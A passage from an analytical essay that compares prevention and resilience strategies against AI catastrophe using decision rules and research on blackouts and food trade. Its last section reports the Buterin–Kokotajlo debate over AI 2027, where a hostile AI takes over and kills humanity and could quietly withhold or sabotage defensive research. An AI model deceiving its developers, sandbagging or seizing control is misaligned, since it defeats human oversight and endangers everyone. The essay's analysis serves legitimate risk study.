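If no catastrophe was coming, prevention still has a loss of 10 because it delays useful AI. Resilience has a loss of only 4, since spare transformers are also useful after storms. In the last column's scenario, companies will build a hostile superintelligence unless someone stops them. Prevention's loss of 40 there is an average over the cases where it succeeds and the cases where it fails.

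A government can start by discarding any strategy that is never better than some alternative and is worse in at least one future. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that researchers essentially agree on this step. It rules out none of the three strategies. Dominitz and Manski say there are reasonable methods for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one.

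Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from strategy *a* in future *s*. If the government can put a probability *p*(*s*) on each future, it can choose the strategy with the smallest **expected loss**:

Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*).

The other methods do without probabilities. Abraham Wald studied the rule of choosing the strategy with the smallest **worst-case loss**:

maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*).

In 1951 Leonard Savage criticised this rule as too pessimistic and suggested looking at regret instead. Regret is the difference between a strategy's loss and the smallest loss that any available strategy would have had in the same future. In an infrastructure collapse, for example, prevention loses 60 and resilience 15, so the regret of prevention is 45. Savage's rule is to choose the strategy with the smallest **maximum regret**:

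maxₛ [*L*(*a*, *s*) − min_b *L*(*b*, *s*)],

where *b* runs through all the available strategies. This is a stricter idea than Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies, which only have to do some good in every future.

The last method is **satisficing**, a term from the economist Herbert Simon for settling on an option that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it in the widest set of circumstances. In the simplest version, the government sets a threshold *T* and counts the futures in which

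*L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *T*.

Three of these methods give the following results.

| Strategy | Worst-case loss | Maximum regret | Futures with a loss of 25 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 60 | 45 | 1 |
| Resilience | 95 | 55 | 3 |
| Mixed | 55 | 15 | 1 |

The mix has the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that these two rules make the same choice only in special cases, so their agreement here is partly luck. Satisficing favours resilience at a threshold of 25, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 30, the mix also passes in three futures, and at 55, only the mix passes in all four.

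To calculate expected loss, suppose that infrastructure collapse and an engineered pandemic each have a 15% probability, and that the remaining 70% is divided between hostile superintelligence and no catastrophe.

| Probability of hostile superintelligence | Prevention | Resilience | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5 | **17.9** | 19.6 |
| 30% | 29.5 | 36.1 | **28.8** |
| 50% | **35.5** | 54.3 | 38.0 |

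Each strategy is best at one of these probabilities, so two people could agree on every loss in the first table and still choose opposite strategies, only because one thinks hostile superintelligence is unlikely and the other expects it.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Real policies have many more than four possible futures. Lempert and colleagues developed a method called robust decision making to deal with them. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best plan. In robust decision making, they start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail:

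1. The people involved list their options, the things they are uncertain about, and the ways they would measure success.
2. A computer model combines these into a large set of scenarios, from hundreds to millions.
3. The computer calculates the regret of each plan and searches for scenarios in which it is large.
4. People look at why the plan failed there, change it or propose another, and run the search again.
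5. When they can't improve the plan further, they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. One plan required pollution to stop growing by 2010. Using a computer, they found that the plan would fail badly if cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, because meeting the target would wreck those countries' economies. So they tested a plan with a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the cost went above 1% of GDP.

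This plan did better, but a new search found a future in which it also failed. In that future, people were extremely sensitive to pollution, and relaxing the target led to waves of epidemics. Lempert and colleagues admit that this future is perverse, since its leaders in poorer countries care nothing about public health, but add that perverse futures occasionally happen. The plan had high regret in 51 of about 2,300 sampled futures.

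The fifth step is particularly useful when experts disagree. In the invented example, with collapse and pandemic still at 15% each, resilience has the smallest expected loss until the probability of hostile superintelligence reaches about 14%. The mix is then best up to about 34%, and prevention is best above that. The government would therefore choose prevention whether the probability is 40% or 70%, but it still has to decide whether it is 5% or 40%, which is closer to what the two camps disagree about.

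Lempert and colleagues found that robust plans are often adaptive: they specify what to do now, what to watch for, and how to respond. For example, a government could repair the grid and pass a licensing law now, but bring the law into force only once tests showed that AI systems could do research without people. Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders can use adaptability as an excuse to put off hard choices. An adaptive plan also works only if the warning comes before the harm, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning about superintelligence would come early enough.

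The method's main weakness is that its set of futures may be too narrow. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than miss an important one, because people can remove the impossible ones later. But a strict regret or worst-case rule gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one, so someone could win the argument by inventing a terrible enough scenario. Lempert and colleagues recognise this problem and look for plans with small regret across a wide range of futures, without requiring the smallest maximum regret.

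Robust strategies don't suit everyone. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a lot for great wealth and care most about the few futures in which they could get it. Similarly, someone with an incurable disease might accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would, in the hope of a cure.

### Why measures of robustness disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compared eleven measures of robustness and found that each combines three choices: what to measure, which futures to include, and how to turn the results into one number. The table shows these choices for the methods above, using an equally weighted average in place of expected loss.

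| Method | What it measures | Futures included | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Loss | All | Mean |
| Worst-case loss | Loss | The worst | Only one figure |
| Maximum regret | Gap from the best option | The one with the largest gap | Only one figure |
| Satisficing | Whether the loss is acceptable | All | Share that pass |

McPhail and colleagues then applied the measures to three water-management problems. The first was Adelaide's water supply, with 72 plans and 125 scenarios. The second was the operation of Lake Como in Italy, with 19 policies and 28 scenarios. The third was flood protection on an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two plans in the same order.

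Average performance and maximum regret gave the same order for 89–100% of pairs of plans, depending on the problem. Other measures often ranked plans differently, especially if they combined the results in different ways. In Adelaide, the average and a measure of how peaked the distribution of results was gave the same order for only 9% of pairs, so switching between them would have reversed most of the ranking.

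How often two measures agreed also depended on the problem. The worst-case rule agreed with maximum regret on 89–98% of pairs of plans for Lake Como and the imaginary river, but on only 46% for Adelaide. Many Adelaide plans never supplied enough water in their worst future, so the worst-case rule treated them as equally bad, even though their results in other futures differed greatly.

The same could happen with AI if hostile superintelligence causes a loss of 100 whatever the government does. All three strategies then have the same worst-case loss. They also have no regret in that future, because nothing would have worked better. Resilience is the best strategy in each of the other futures, so its maximum regret is zero, the smallest of the three. This result is sensible because there is no point in adopting protection that can't work. The case for prevention therefore depends on a real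 chance of stopping superintelligence as well as on how deadly it would be.

McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a robustness measure to fit the decision. Satisficing makes sense when there is a limit that nobody should cross, such as a city running out of water. Regret is more useful when people worry about paying for protection they turn out not to need. Both concerns apply to AI, since extinction looks like a limit that nobody should cross and an unnecessary worldwide halt would be expensive. Reasonable people could pick different measures because they worry about different mistakes.

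### Does counting futures hide a forecast?

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing as a general rule for decisions under deep uncertainty, starting with its appeal. It seems wiser to choose a policy that does reasonably well on most of the probabilities that fit the evidence than to follow the philosopher John Broome, who recommends that climate policymakers make their best guess at the probabilities and minimise expected harm. A policy that is best on that guess could be catastrophic on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

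But "most" is hard to define without using probabilities. If a government prefers resilience because it does acceptably in three futures out of four, it is in effect giving each future a probability of 25%. Someone who put the probability of hostile superintelligence, the future in which resilience fails, at 65% would give resilience only a 35% chance of an acceptable result.

The count also depends on how an analyst divides up the futures, so the ranking can change even when nothing about the world has. At a threshold of 40, all three strategies pass in three of the four futures. If the analyst splits infrastructure collapse into a cyberattack and a solar storm, with the same losses for each, resilience and the mix pass in four of five and prevention in three. If the analyst instead splits hostile superintelligence into a fast takeover and a slow one, prevention passes in four of five and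 the others in three.

Analysts could try to avoid this by counting probability estimates instead of futures. In the expected-loss example, the probability of hostile superintelligence can be anything from 0% to 70%. Prevention is best from 34% to 70%, the widest range for any strategy. But giving every figure between 0% and 70% equal weight amounts to using their average, 35%, so a government that does this is still making a forecast. Savage raised a similar objection.

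A possible reply from Mogensen and Thorstad is that the objection assumes one of the figures is right and the government just doesn't know which. If the evidence is too thin to support any single figure, the whole range may be the best description of what people know, and measuring part of the range is not the same as assigning a probability. They aren't sure how convincing this reply is. It also doesn't help with counting futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

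They also ask why a government should look for options that are good enough on most estimates rather than the one that is best on the largest number of them. They answer with an analogy to voting, in which each probability estimate is a voter. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If there are two versions of the subsidy on offer, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. This doesn't happen if people can vote for every option they find acceptable, because most supporters of one subsidy would also accept the other. Avoiding such splits is valuable in AI policy because a government could divide a mixed strategy into dozens of options with slightly different budgets.

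It works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. Lempert and colleagues judge plans by regret, which depends on what other plans are available. Suppose someone adds constant surveillance of the whole population to the invented example, with losses of 70, 80, 60 and 5. Surveillance would be a terrible choice in every future except the last, but it does so well there that the maximum regret of the mix rises from 15 to 50, while that of prevention stays at 45. Prevention now has the lowest maximum regret, even though nobody using the rule would choose surveillance, which has a maximum regret of 66.

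Mogensen and Thorstad also prefer a fixed threshold because a catastrophe is bad no matter how few alternatives there were. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable, for instance, would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. That is true, but a loss that nobody can avoid gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another. A fixed threshold also has a weakness of its own, because it treats all failures alike. At a threshold of 25, a loss of 28 counts the same as a loss of 95.

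Mogensen and Thorstad say that another voting method might be even better. They note that nobody can check how well these rules work for long-term policy, because the long-term results aren't known yet. The case for robust satisficing therefore rests mostly on how reasonable it seems.

### Severity, extinction and missing futures

The number of routes to catastrophe that a strategy covers is a poor guide to its value unless the count also reflects how bad each one is. This matters for resilience because its advocates often point out that it helps with many kinds of disaster. In the invented example, resilience is the best strategy in three of the four futures, where it beats prevention by 6, 45 and 5 points, but it loses to prevention by 55 in the fourth. If all four futures are equally likely, its average advantage over prevention is only a quarter of a point.

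Capping losses at 100 can hide a disagreement, because extinction then can't be twice as bad as an infrastructure collapse with a loss of 60. Many people would say it is far worse. If they multiply the losses in the last column by 100, to 4,000 for prevention, 9,500 for resilience and 5,500 for the mix, prevention has the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret. It also has the smallest expected loss whenever the probability of hostile superintelligence is above about 0.4%. Satisficing at a threshold of 25 still favours resilience, because it counts the futures in which a strategy's loss exceeds 25, however large the loss.

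Raising the losses in the last column by just 10% would give prevention the smallest worst-case loss, at 60 compared with 60.5 for the mix. The scale could also understate the harm of prevention. If a halt led to a permanent world dictatorship, for example, a loss of 10 when no catastrophe was coming would be much too low.

The choice of which futures to include can decide the result. Without the last column, resilience is the best strategy in every remaining future, and the government would discard the other two strategies at the start. Dominitz and Manski warn against this mistake of leaving out realistic possibilities, which makes a reasonable option look pointless. They also warn against including so many possibilities that analysts ignore what people know.

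The invented example leaves out several routes to catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment and a seizure of power by a small group. It also has no future in which prevention itself causes the disaster, such as a war that starts when one country bombs another's data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor might remove the last column, while the AI Futures Project might add several more like it. A government that picks a strategy for its robustness doesn't need to agree on exact probabilities, but it still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

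### Applying these methods to AI policy

Climate researchers use these methods with detailed models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies that are each the best for one version of a model, and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret across all versions. As its title indicates, allowing for doubt about the models favours faster cuts in emissions. The study also considers average regret, which ranks strategies in the same order as average loss if every future has the same weight, because every strategy is compared with the same best result in each future.

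Work on AI governance has begun to draw on this field. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty and proposes three aims: policymakers should be able to act early and expand their response, rules should change quickly as conditions change, and the level of risk that triggers action should suit complex systems, in which small causes can have large effects. The second aim resembles the adaptive plans of Lempert and colleagues, and the third requires a threshold, as satisficing does. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites robust decision making and a study that used it to assess state support for nuclear programmes in the UK.

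The full method would be harder to use for AI than for the climate. Climate researchers can check parts of their models against past temperatures and emissions, but no superintelligence has existed to provide similar data. Both the losses and the probabilities in a table for AI would therefore be guesses. Running a million scenarios could show what follows from those guesses, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

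A government can still use the reasoning behind these methods to compare real proposals. A short checklist would cover:

- **Coverage, weighted by severity.** In which futures does the policy reduce harm, by how much, and how bad would those futures be? A small reduction in the risk of extinction may be worth more than good protection against several kinds of blackout.
- **Independence from disputed forecasts.** Would the policy still be worthwhile if AI progressed much faster or slower than its supporters expect? If not, how likely would the other forecast have to be before a different policy was better?
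- **Benefit if no catastrophe comes.** Some spending on resilience is useful in ordinary years, while a permanent stock of emergency food may just cost money.
- **Effect on other strategies.** Does the policy make other measures easier, as manual controls do for withdrawing a flawed model, or harder, as open release does for licensing?
- **Reversibility.** A government can sell a stockpile or lift a ban, but it can't recall a published model and may struggle to dismantle a surveillance system.
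- **Cost.** This includes delayed medicines and lost freedom as well as money. The fair comparison is with the best alternative use of the same resources, since nearly any policy looks good next to doing nothing.

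## What happens when power, networks and trade fail

The claim that the same preparations help against many different catastrophes should be strongest for electricity, computer networks and food. As far as anyone knows, AI has not caused a large failure of any of these. The AI-assisted attack that the European Commission confirmed in November 2026 reached office software, not infrastructure. The evidence therefore comes from accidents and conventional attacks, which mostly lasted hours or days, and from computer models of much longer failures.

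### Real outages

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal had a blackout much like the European one imagined earlier, although no attack caused it. The first power stations disconnected at 12:32, and a cascade lasting about 90 seconds cut off all electricity users in both countries, according to the engineering website Digital Substation. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that around 60 million people were affected.

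The failure began when several factors together made the voltage rise quickly, according to an expert panel's findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Power stations disconnect automatically to protect their equipment when the voltage gets too high, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The panel called this a "perfect storm" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, had written that events went far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must keep working after losing any single component. The company has an interest in calling the event exceptional. Even a grid that meets this rule may not withstand an attack, because attackers would try to cause several failures at once.

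The automatic disconnections spread the blackout but also kept it short, because engineers had to restart the grid rather than rebuild it. In Portugal they began with "black-start islands", small areas around power stations that can start without outside electricity. Power Peak Digest reports that the first attempts failed and some lines repeatedly cut out. Even so, the Portuguese transmission network was back after 12 hours and the Spanish one after 16. Outside Spain and Portugal, only a small area of south-west France had brief disturbances, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

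Software failures have spread further than this but done less harm. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. In October 2025, a fault in the address system of an Amazon database service in Virginia disrupted websites and apps in many countries for about 15 hours. A month later, an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that many websites use for speed and security, stopped much of the traffic through its network for about three hours. In each case the engineers had electricity and working phones, and nobody was trying to undo their repairs.

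Grid operators have also recovered from real cyberattacks. In *No Place to Hide*, a review of research on which countries could best withstand a global catastrophe, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) recount that Ukraine went back to running its grid by hand after Russian attacks disrupted the digital controls. They add that operators of more modern grids are less likely to have this option.

These cases support the claim that general preparations work, at least for short failures. Black-start equipment and manual controls are useful whether the cause is poor voltage management or a foreign attack. None of the failures lasted long enough to show what happens when food runs out.

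### Weeks, months and years without electricity

The 2019 blackouts in Venezuela are one of the few real-world tests of how a long outage affects food supplies. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, built a model that links the electricity grid to fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. They checked it against the Venezuelan blackouts and then applied it to two disasters in the United States.

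In the first scenario, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, which recovers within weeks or months. People eat much less, but there are probably still enough calories for everyone if the country shares its food fairly. In the second, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse that wrecks electronics across most of the country, and recovery takes a year, which could cause a famine. In the model, the length of an outage seems to matter more than how severe its first day is, but the model was checked against only one country's blackouts, which is limited evidence about another's.

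*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models crop yields after a worldwide loss of electricity that stops most industry. It uses farming data from around 2010 to estimate how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then removes most of these inputs from the model. In the first year, farmers still have diesel for their tractors and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that they have none of these and rely on cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

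| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss of yield in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |

In later years, North America and Oceania lose almost half their yields and Europe 44%, while Africa loses only about a quarter. Parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. Today, the regions that lose least use little fertiliser and machinery, but they also grow less food per hectare.

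These figures are rough. The model implies that rice would grow better without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues find surprising. The model also leaves out seeds, although most maize farmers plant hybrid varieties that specialised companies breed to perform well for a single year. Few farmers in rich countries know how to work with draft animals. Moersdorf and colleagues therefore expect the real losses to be larger, and cite an earlier estimate of 60%.

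### Food trade after a catastrophe

In *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) define these failures as food shortages so severe that governments and companies can't cope. They list AI among the possible causes, along with war, climate change, volcanoes and pandemics. They see a serious chance of an unprecedented shock to the food system this century and want a new field of research to prepare for one.

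How far such a shock would spread depends partly on trade. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled this for wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat. The model has three steps:

1. It links countries by the amount of each crop they traded in 2022, ignoring the smaller flows.
2. A catastrophe lowers yields by a different percentage in each country.
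3. Each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields, and importers find no new suppliers.

Jehn and colleagues compared two catastrophes. One is a worldwide loss of electricity, for which they used the later-year yields from Moersdorf and colleagues. The other is a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, in which smoke from 250 explosions blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Both reduce wheat yields by about the same amount in the median country, but they affect trade very differently.

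After the loss of electricity, most countries would lose 20–30% of their wheat imports, and some in Africa and Europe would lose 40–60%. After the nuclear war, most would lose at least half, and a few, such as Norway and Mongolia, would lose nearly all of them. This is because the cold would do the most harm in Canada, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which export much of the world's wheat. Australia would be the only major exporter left. Türkiye would lose about 8 million tonnes of imports.

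The other crops follow a similar pattern. Nearly every country in the northern hemisphere loses most or all of its maize imports after the war. Rice losses are smaller, at 30–50%, because India, the largest exporter, stays fairly warm.

When a country loses imports, the effect on its food supply depends on how much of that supply was imported. A country that imports 10% of its wheat and loses all of those imports loses 10% of its wheat supply, while a country that imports 80% and loses half of those imports loses 40%. Either country's own harvest may also fail.

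The model probably understates the damage because it leaves out panic and politics. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls by 30%, it still exports 14 tonnes in the model, although the 70 it grew are not enough to feed its own people. A real government would probably ban exports. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as the minimum change to expect. *International crop trade networks* (2019), which analyses trade between 176 countries, finds that rice is especially prone to export restrictions that spread from one country to the next. Rice might therefore be less dependable than the yield model suggests.

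Jehn and colleagues also leave out the fuel and machinery that move food, so their comparison covers only how lower yields affect trade. They accept that losing electricity could turn out worse than the war, because ships can't deliver grain without fuel, however good the harvest.

They do estimate, by combining published figures, that the chance of at least one major shock to yields this century is over 90%, but they call such numbers highly uncertain. Most of that probability comes from harvests failing in several major farming regions at once, which could mean a global loss of around 10%. This estimate is a good reason to prepare for bad harvests, but it doesn't mean a worldwide blackout is likely.

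### Which measures help, and what they cost

Without industry, changing what people grow and eat would help most. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* models a world where people stop using edible crops for animal feed and fuel, waste less food, and plant more peas and beans, which take nitrogen from the air. They also burn wood from landfills to recover nutrients for the soil. Together, these measures could feed everyone. Extra farmland, wind-powered fishing boats and calories from crop residues could raise the food supply to several times what people need.

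A rough calculation shows why diet and waste matter so much. According to Westword's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*, the world produces about 5,600 calories per person per day, and a typical adult needs 2,100. If production fell by 48%, the remaining 2,900 or so would be enough if people ate nearly all of the food themselves. If they wasted a third, as people in many rich countries do today, they would have about 1,900, which is less than they need.

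Food must also reach the people who need it. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues suggest growing crops such as potatoes closer to cities, using animals to pull vehicles, and fitting cargo ships with sails. They also want a network of shortwave radios so that governments could tell people there is a plan. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) has published a study of cars modified to generate electricity from wood gas. These cars could power a few critical services. Many of these ideas still need practical tests.

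Protecting the grid would avoid most of these problems but would cost much more. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion for the American grid and about $100 billion worldwide, with protection against cyberattacks costing extra. They consider storing several years of food too expensive, and Moersdorf and colleagues note that the world's food reserves typically last only four to seven months.

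Some measures help only in certain catastrophes. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a scenario in which the United States can grow no crops, catch no fish and import nothing, perhaps because of biological warfare. It examines whether the country could start making enough food without outdoor crops before its reserves ran out. Making food this way would require American industry to keep working, so it wouldn't help in a long national blackout.

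Denkenberger and colleagues also compared preparing for the loss of industry with research on making advanced AI safe. They ran two versions of a model many times, drawing the inputs at random from a range of estimates. In both versions, the next dollar was almost certain to do more good for the long-term future if it went to preparation. After $30 million of spending on preparation, the probability that this was still true was 88% in one version and about 50% in the other.

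This comparison is directly relevant to the choice between resilience and prevention, but it is weak evidence. One version relied partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, and the other used estimates from one of the researchers. The estimates also date from 2021, before several years of rapid AI progress. It is easier to accept the more modest conclusion that the first few million dollars in a neglected field can achieve a lot, even if prevention deserves most of the money.

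Most of these models also come from a small group of researchers with links to ALLFED, which campaigns for this kind of preparation. Some studies use each other's results as inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Do different causes need different preparations?

The table compares four possible causes of a long blackout, based on work by Denkenberger and colleagues and by Moersdorf and colleagues, and on the review by Jehn and colleagues.

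| Cause | What fails first | State of the equipment | What recovery needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Control software | Mostly intact, though some attacks destroy machines | Clean software and manual controls |
| War | Power stations, substations or electronics | Destroyed in many places | Large transformers, which take 12–24 months to make |
| Solar storm | Transformers on long power lines | Damaged if operators don't act in time | Forecasts beforehand, transformers afterwards |
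| Severe pandemic | Staffing | Intact at first | Healthy, trained workers |

All four would eventually stop water pumps, phones, fuel production and food deliveries, because these depend on electricity. Backup radios, local food stores and the ability to restart a grid in sections would help in every case. A government would also need them if it deliberately shut down the grid to stop a hostile AI, an option Gruetzemacher considers.

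Other preparations are more specialised. Spare transformers are valuable after a war but don't help when engineers are too sick to work. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a pandemic could cause a blackout without directly damaging any equipment. Workers stay at home because they are ill or afraid, and nobody repairs the power lines that storms bring down. Small blackouts multiply until supply and demand no longer match, and power stations shut down to prevent damage. Too few staff are left to restart them. Phones and fuel supplies then fail, so spare parts can't arrive either. Soldiers trained to run power stations might prevent this, but they would need the training before the pandemic began.

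Solar storms are unusual because forecasters can see them coming, so operators can switch off the grid for a few hours. A grid without current is much less likely to be damaged. Experts disagree about how bad a severe storm would be. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* notes that very long outages are unlikely according to some studies, while the review by Jehn and colleagues cites estimated losses as high as 10–15% of the world economy.

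Sometimes protection against one disaster increases the harm from another. During COVID-19, according to the same review, island countries had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 in other countries, partly because islands can close their borders. But an island that needs a new transformer is far from anyone who can supply one. Solar panels help in a blackout but produce less power when smoke from a nuclear war blocks the sun. Old power grids are easier to run by hand, while modern digital systems make it easier to track a disease.

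The review finds few such conflicts for good government and decentralisation. Countries with less corruption and more public trust did better during COVID-19, and both are useful even when there is no catastrophe. However, the review counted a factor if just one source linked it to resilience, even if that source relied only on theory, so it is a useful list of ideas but can't show how much each one would help.

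### When trade is the better protection

Depending on other countries for food can make people safer from ordinary harvest failures. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) studied harvests from 1961 to 2023. In a typical country, production in the worst year fell by about 30%, usually because of drought. Worldwide falls of more than 5% were rare, because a bad year in one place was usually a normal or good year somewhere else.

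Suppose ten countries each grow 100 tonnes of grain a year and need 90. If drought destroys 30 tonnes in one country, it is 20 tonnes short. Its people go hungry without trade, but with it, each of the other nine can send just over 2 tonnes and still have more than it needs. Trade can cover three such droughts at once, since the three countries need 60 tonnes and the other seven have 70 to spare. If four countries have a drought, they need 80 tonnes and the others can spare only 60, and if all ten do, none has any grain to spare.

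After the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 ruined European harvests, only grain from Russia prevented famine, according to *No Place to Hide*. Europe would have suffered more if it had stopped importing food for the sake of resilience.

Self-sufficient farming can also look more resilient than it is. Suppose a modern farm grows 100 tonnes a year and loses 48% of that after a worldwide blackout, leaving 52. A farm that uses little fertiliser grows 70 tonnes and loses only 26%, which also leaves about 52. The second farm loses a smaller share but ends up with no more food, and it grew 30 tonnes less in every year before the blackout. Its advantage is that its owner already knows how to farm without industry.

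Trade protects people only while exporters keep selling and ships keep moving. SITES (2026) estimates that countries export around a quarter of what their farms produce, which spreads risk but also exposes buyers to disruptions elsewhere. In *A Potential Termination Event*, written during the war with Iran, Monbiot (2026) warned that the food system is fragile in the way banks were before the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that this fragility is the main danger, and that a shock such as a fertiliser shortage from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could set off a much wider failure.

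Jehn and colleagues' trade model supports part of his concern. When they removed countries at random, the network weakened slowly, but it collapsed after they removed 10–20% of the most active exporters. Concentration is therefore a bigger problem than trade itself. A country that imports grain from three continents and keeps six months' supply is probably safer than one that tries to grow everything or one that buys from a single cheap exporter.

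Jehn argues in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* that governments should agree on trade rules before a food emergency. For example, they could promise to limit exports only in proportion to their own losses. Nobody knows whether they would keep such a promise during a famine, but even the best-placed countries have a reason to make it. Australia, the country most often identified as resilient in the research, would still need to import fuel and medicine.

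## Whether resilience helps when the threat is AI itself

A hostile AI might undo engineers' repairs after a blackout and could change its methods as people responded. Past blackouts and bad harvests are therefore a weak guide to whether resilience would work against such an AI. Sudden and gradual losses of control over AI also need different defences, because a gradual loss may never involve an attack.

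### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

The most detailed public argument about the sudden case concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against China and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. The AI and its successors win the trust of business and political leaders, take control of the world, and kill humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

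Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, replied in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but his main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

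Against biological attacks, he would combine cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He suggests that these could reduce transmission by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring this down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out. But Buterin estimates the total reduction at 10- to 20-fold, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold reduction. The factors are rough guesses, and their combined effect may be smaller than their product, because people who isolate at home can still infect their families.

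He also expects defenders to win in cybersecurity eventually. Software companies could run a superhuman bug-finder on their code before releasing it, which would leave attackers little to find. He accepts that an attacker who got such a tool first would find many bugs in the short term. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per 1,000 lines of carefully written code, which comes from an AI-generated survey. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts.

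A hostile AI could also persuade people that they need no defences. Buterin proposes an AI that runs on each person's own device and warns them about manipulation. He thinks it might be enough to give it to politicians, officials and a few others who make the important decisions. An app in Taiwan already checks messages on users' phones.

Buterin sets three conditions for resilience to work against a hostile AI: the AI must not already control the local authorities responsible for physical security, it must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. Even then, he doesn't expect humans to win outright, but he hopes that a high chance of the attack partly failing would deter an AI from trying. Like Gruetzemacher's claim about deterrence, this assumes that the AI would rather wait than take that risk.

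### The replies

In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that slower progress would leave more room for defences, that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that it is dangerous to assume one dominant AI is the only way forward. His main objection was that Buterin's defences need AI systems loyal to their users, which nobody in the scenario learns how to make until it is too late. Any protective device people wore would therefore come from the hostile AI or its derivatives.

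Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the same point about defensive technology in general. If the best AI systems are all allied against people, they can fail to invent a crucial defence or supply a poor version. Demski added that a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people can think of, so showing that a particular biological attack would be difficult is only slightly reassuring.

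This last argument is hard to test, since someone could make it against any defence. It is also weaker against general protections than against specific ones. Wildavsky recommended resilience for dangers nobody can foresee, and a town with its own food and electricity is better off after many kinds of attack. But such protections help only if the attack leaves people alive and free to use them.

Tom Davidson doubted that an AI could withhold defences without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the employees would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that such evidence would be too ambiguous to produce agreement inside the company. The AI could run plenty of impressive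 defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden thought that a company united behind the effort could still have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but expected the company's leaders to trust the AI.

Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive first even without sabotage. He asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His example illustrates that a defence can be possible and still not exist because nobody made it a priority. Governments can fix that problem for air filters because they already know how to buy them.

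### How many AI systems, how trustworthy, how fast

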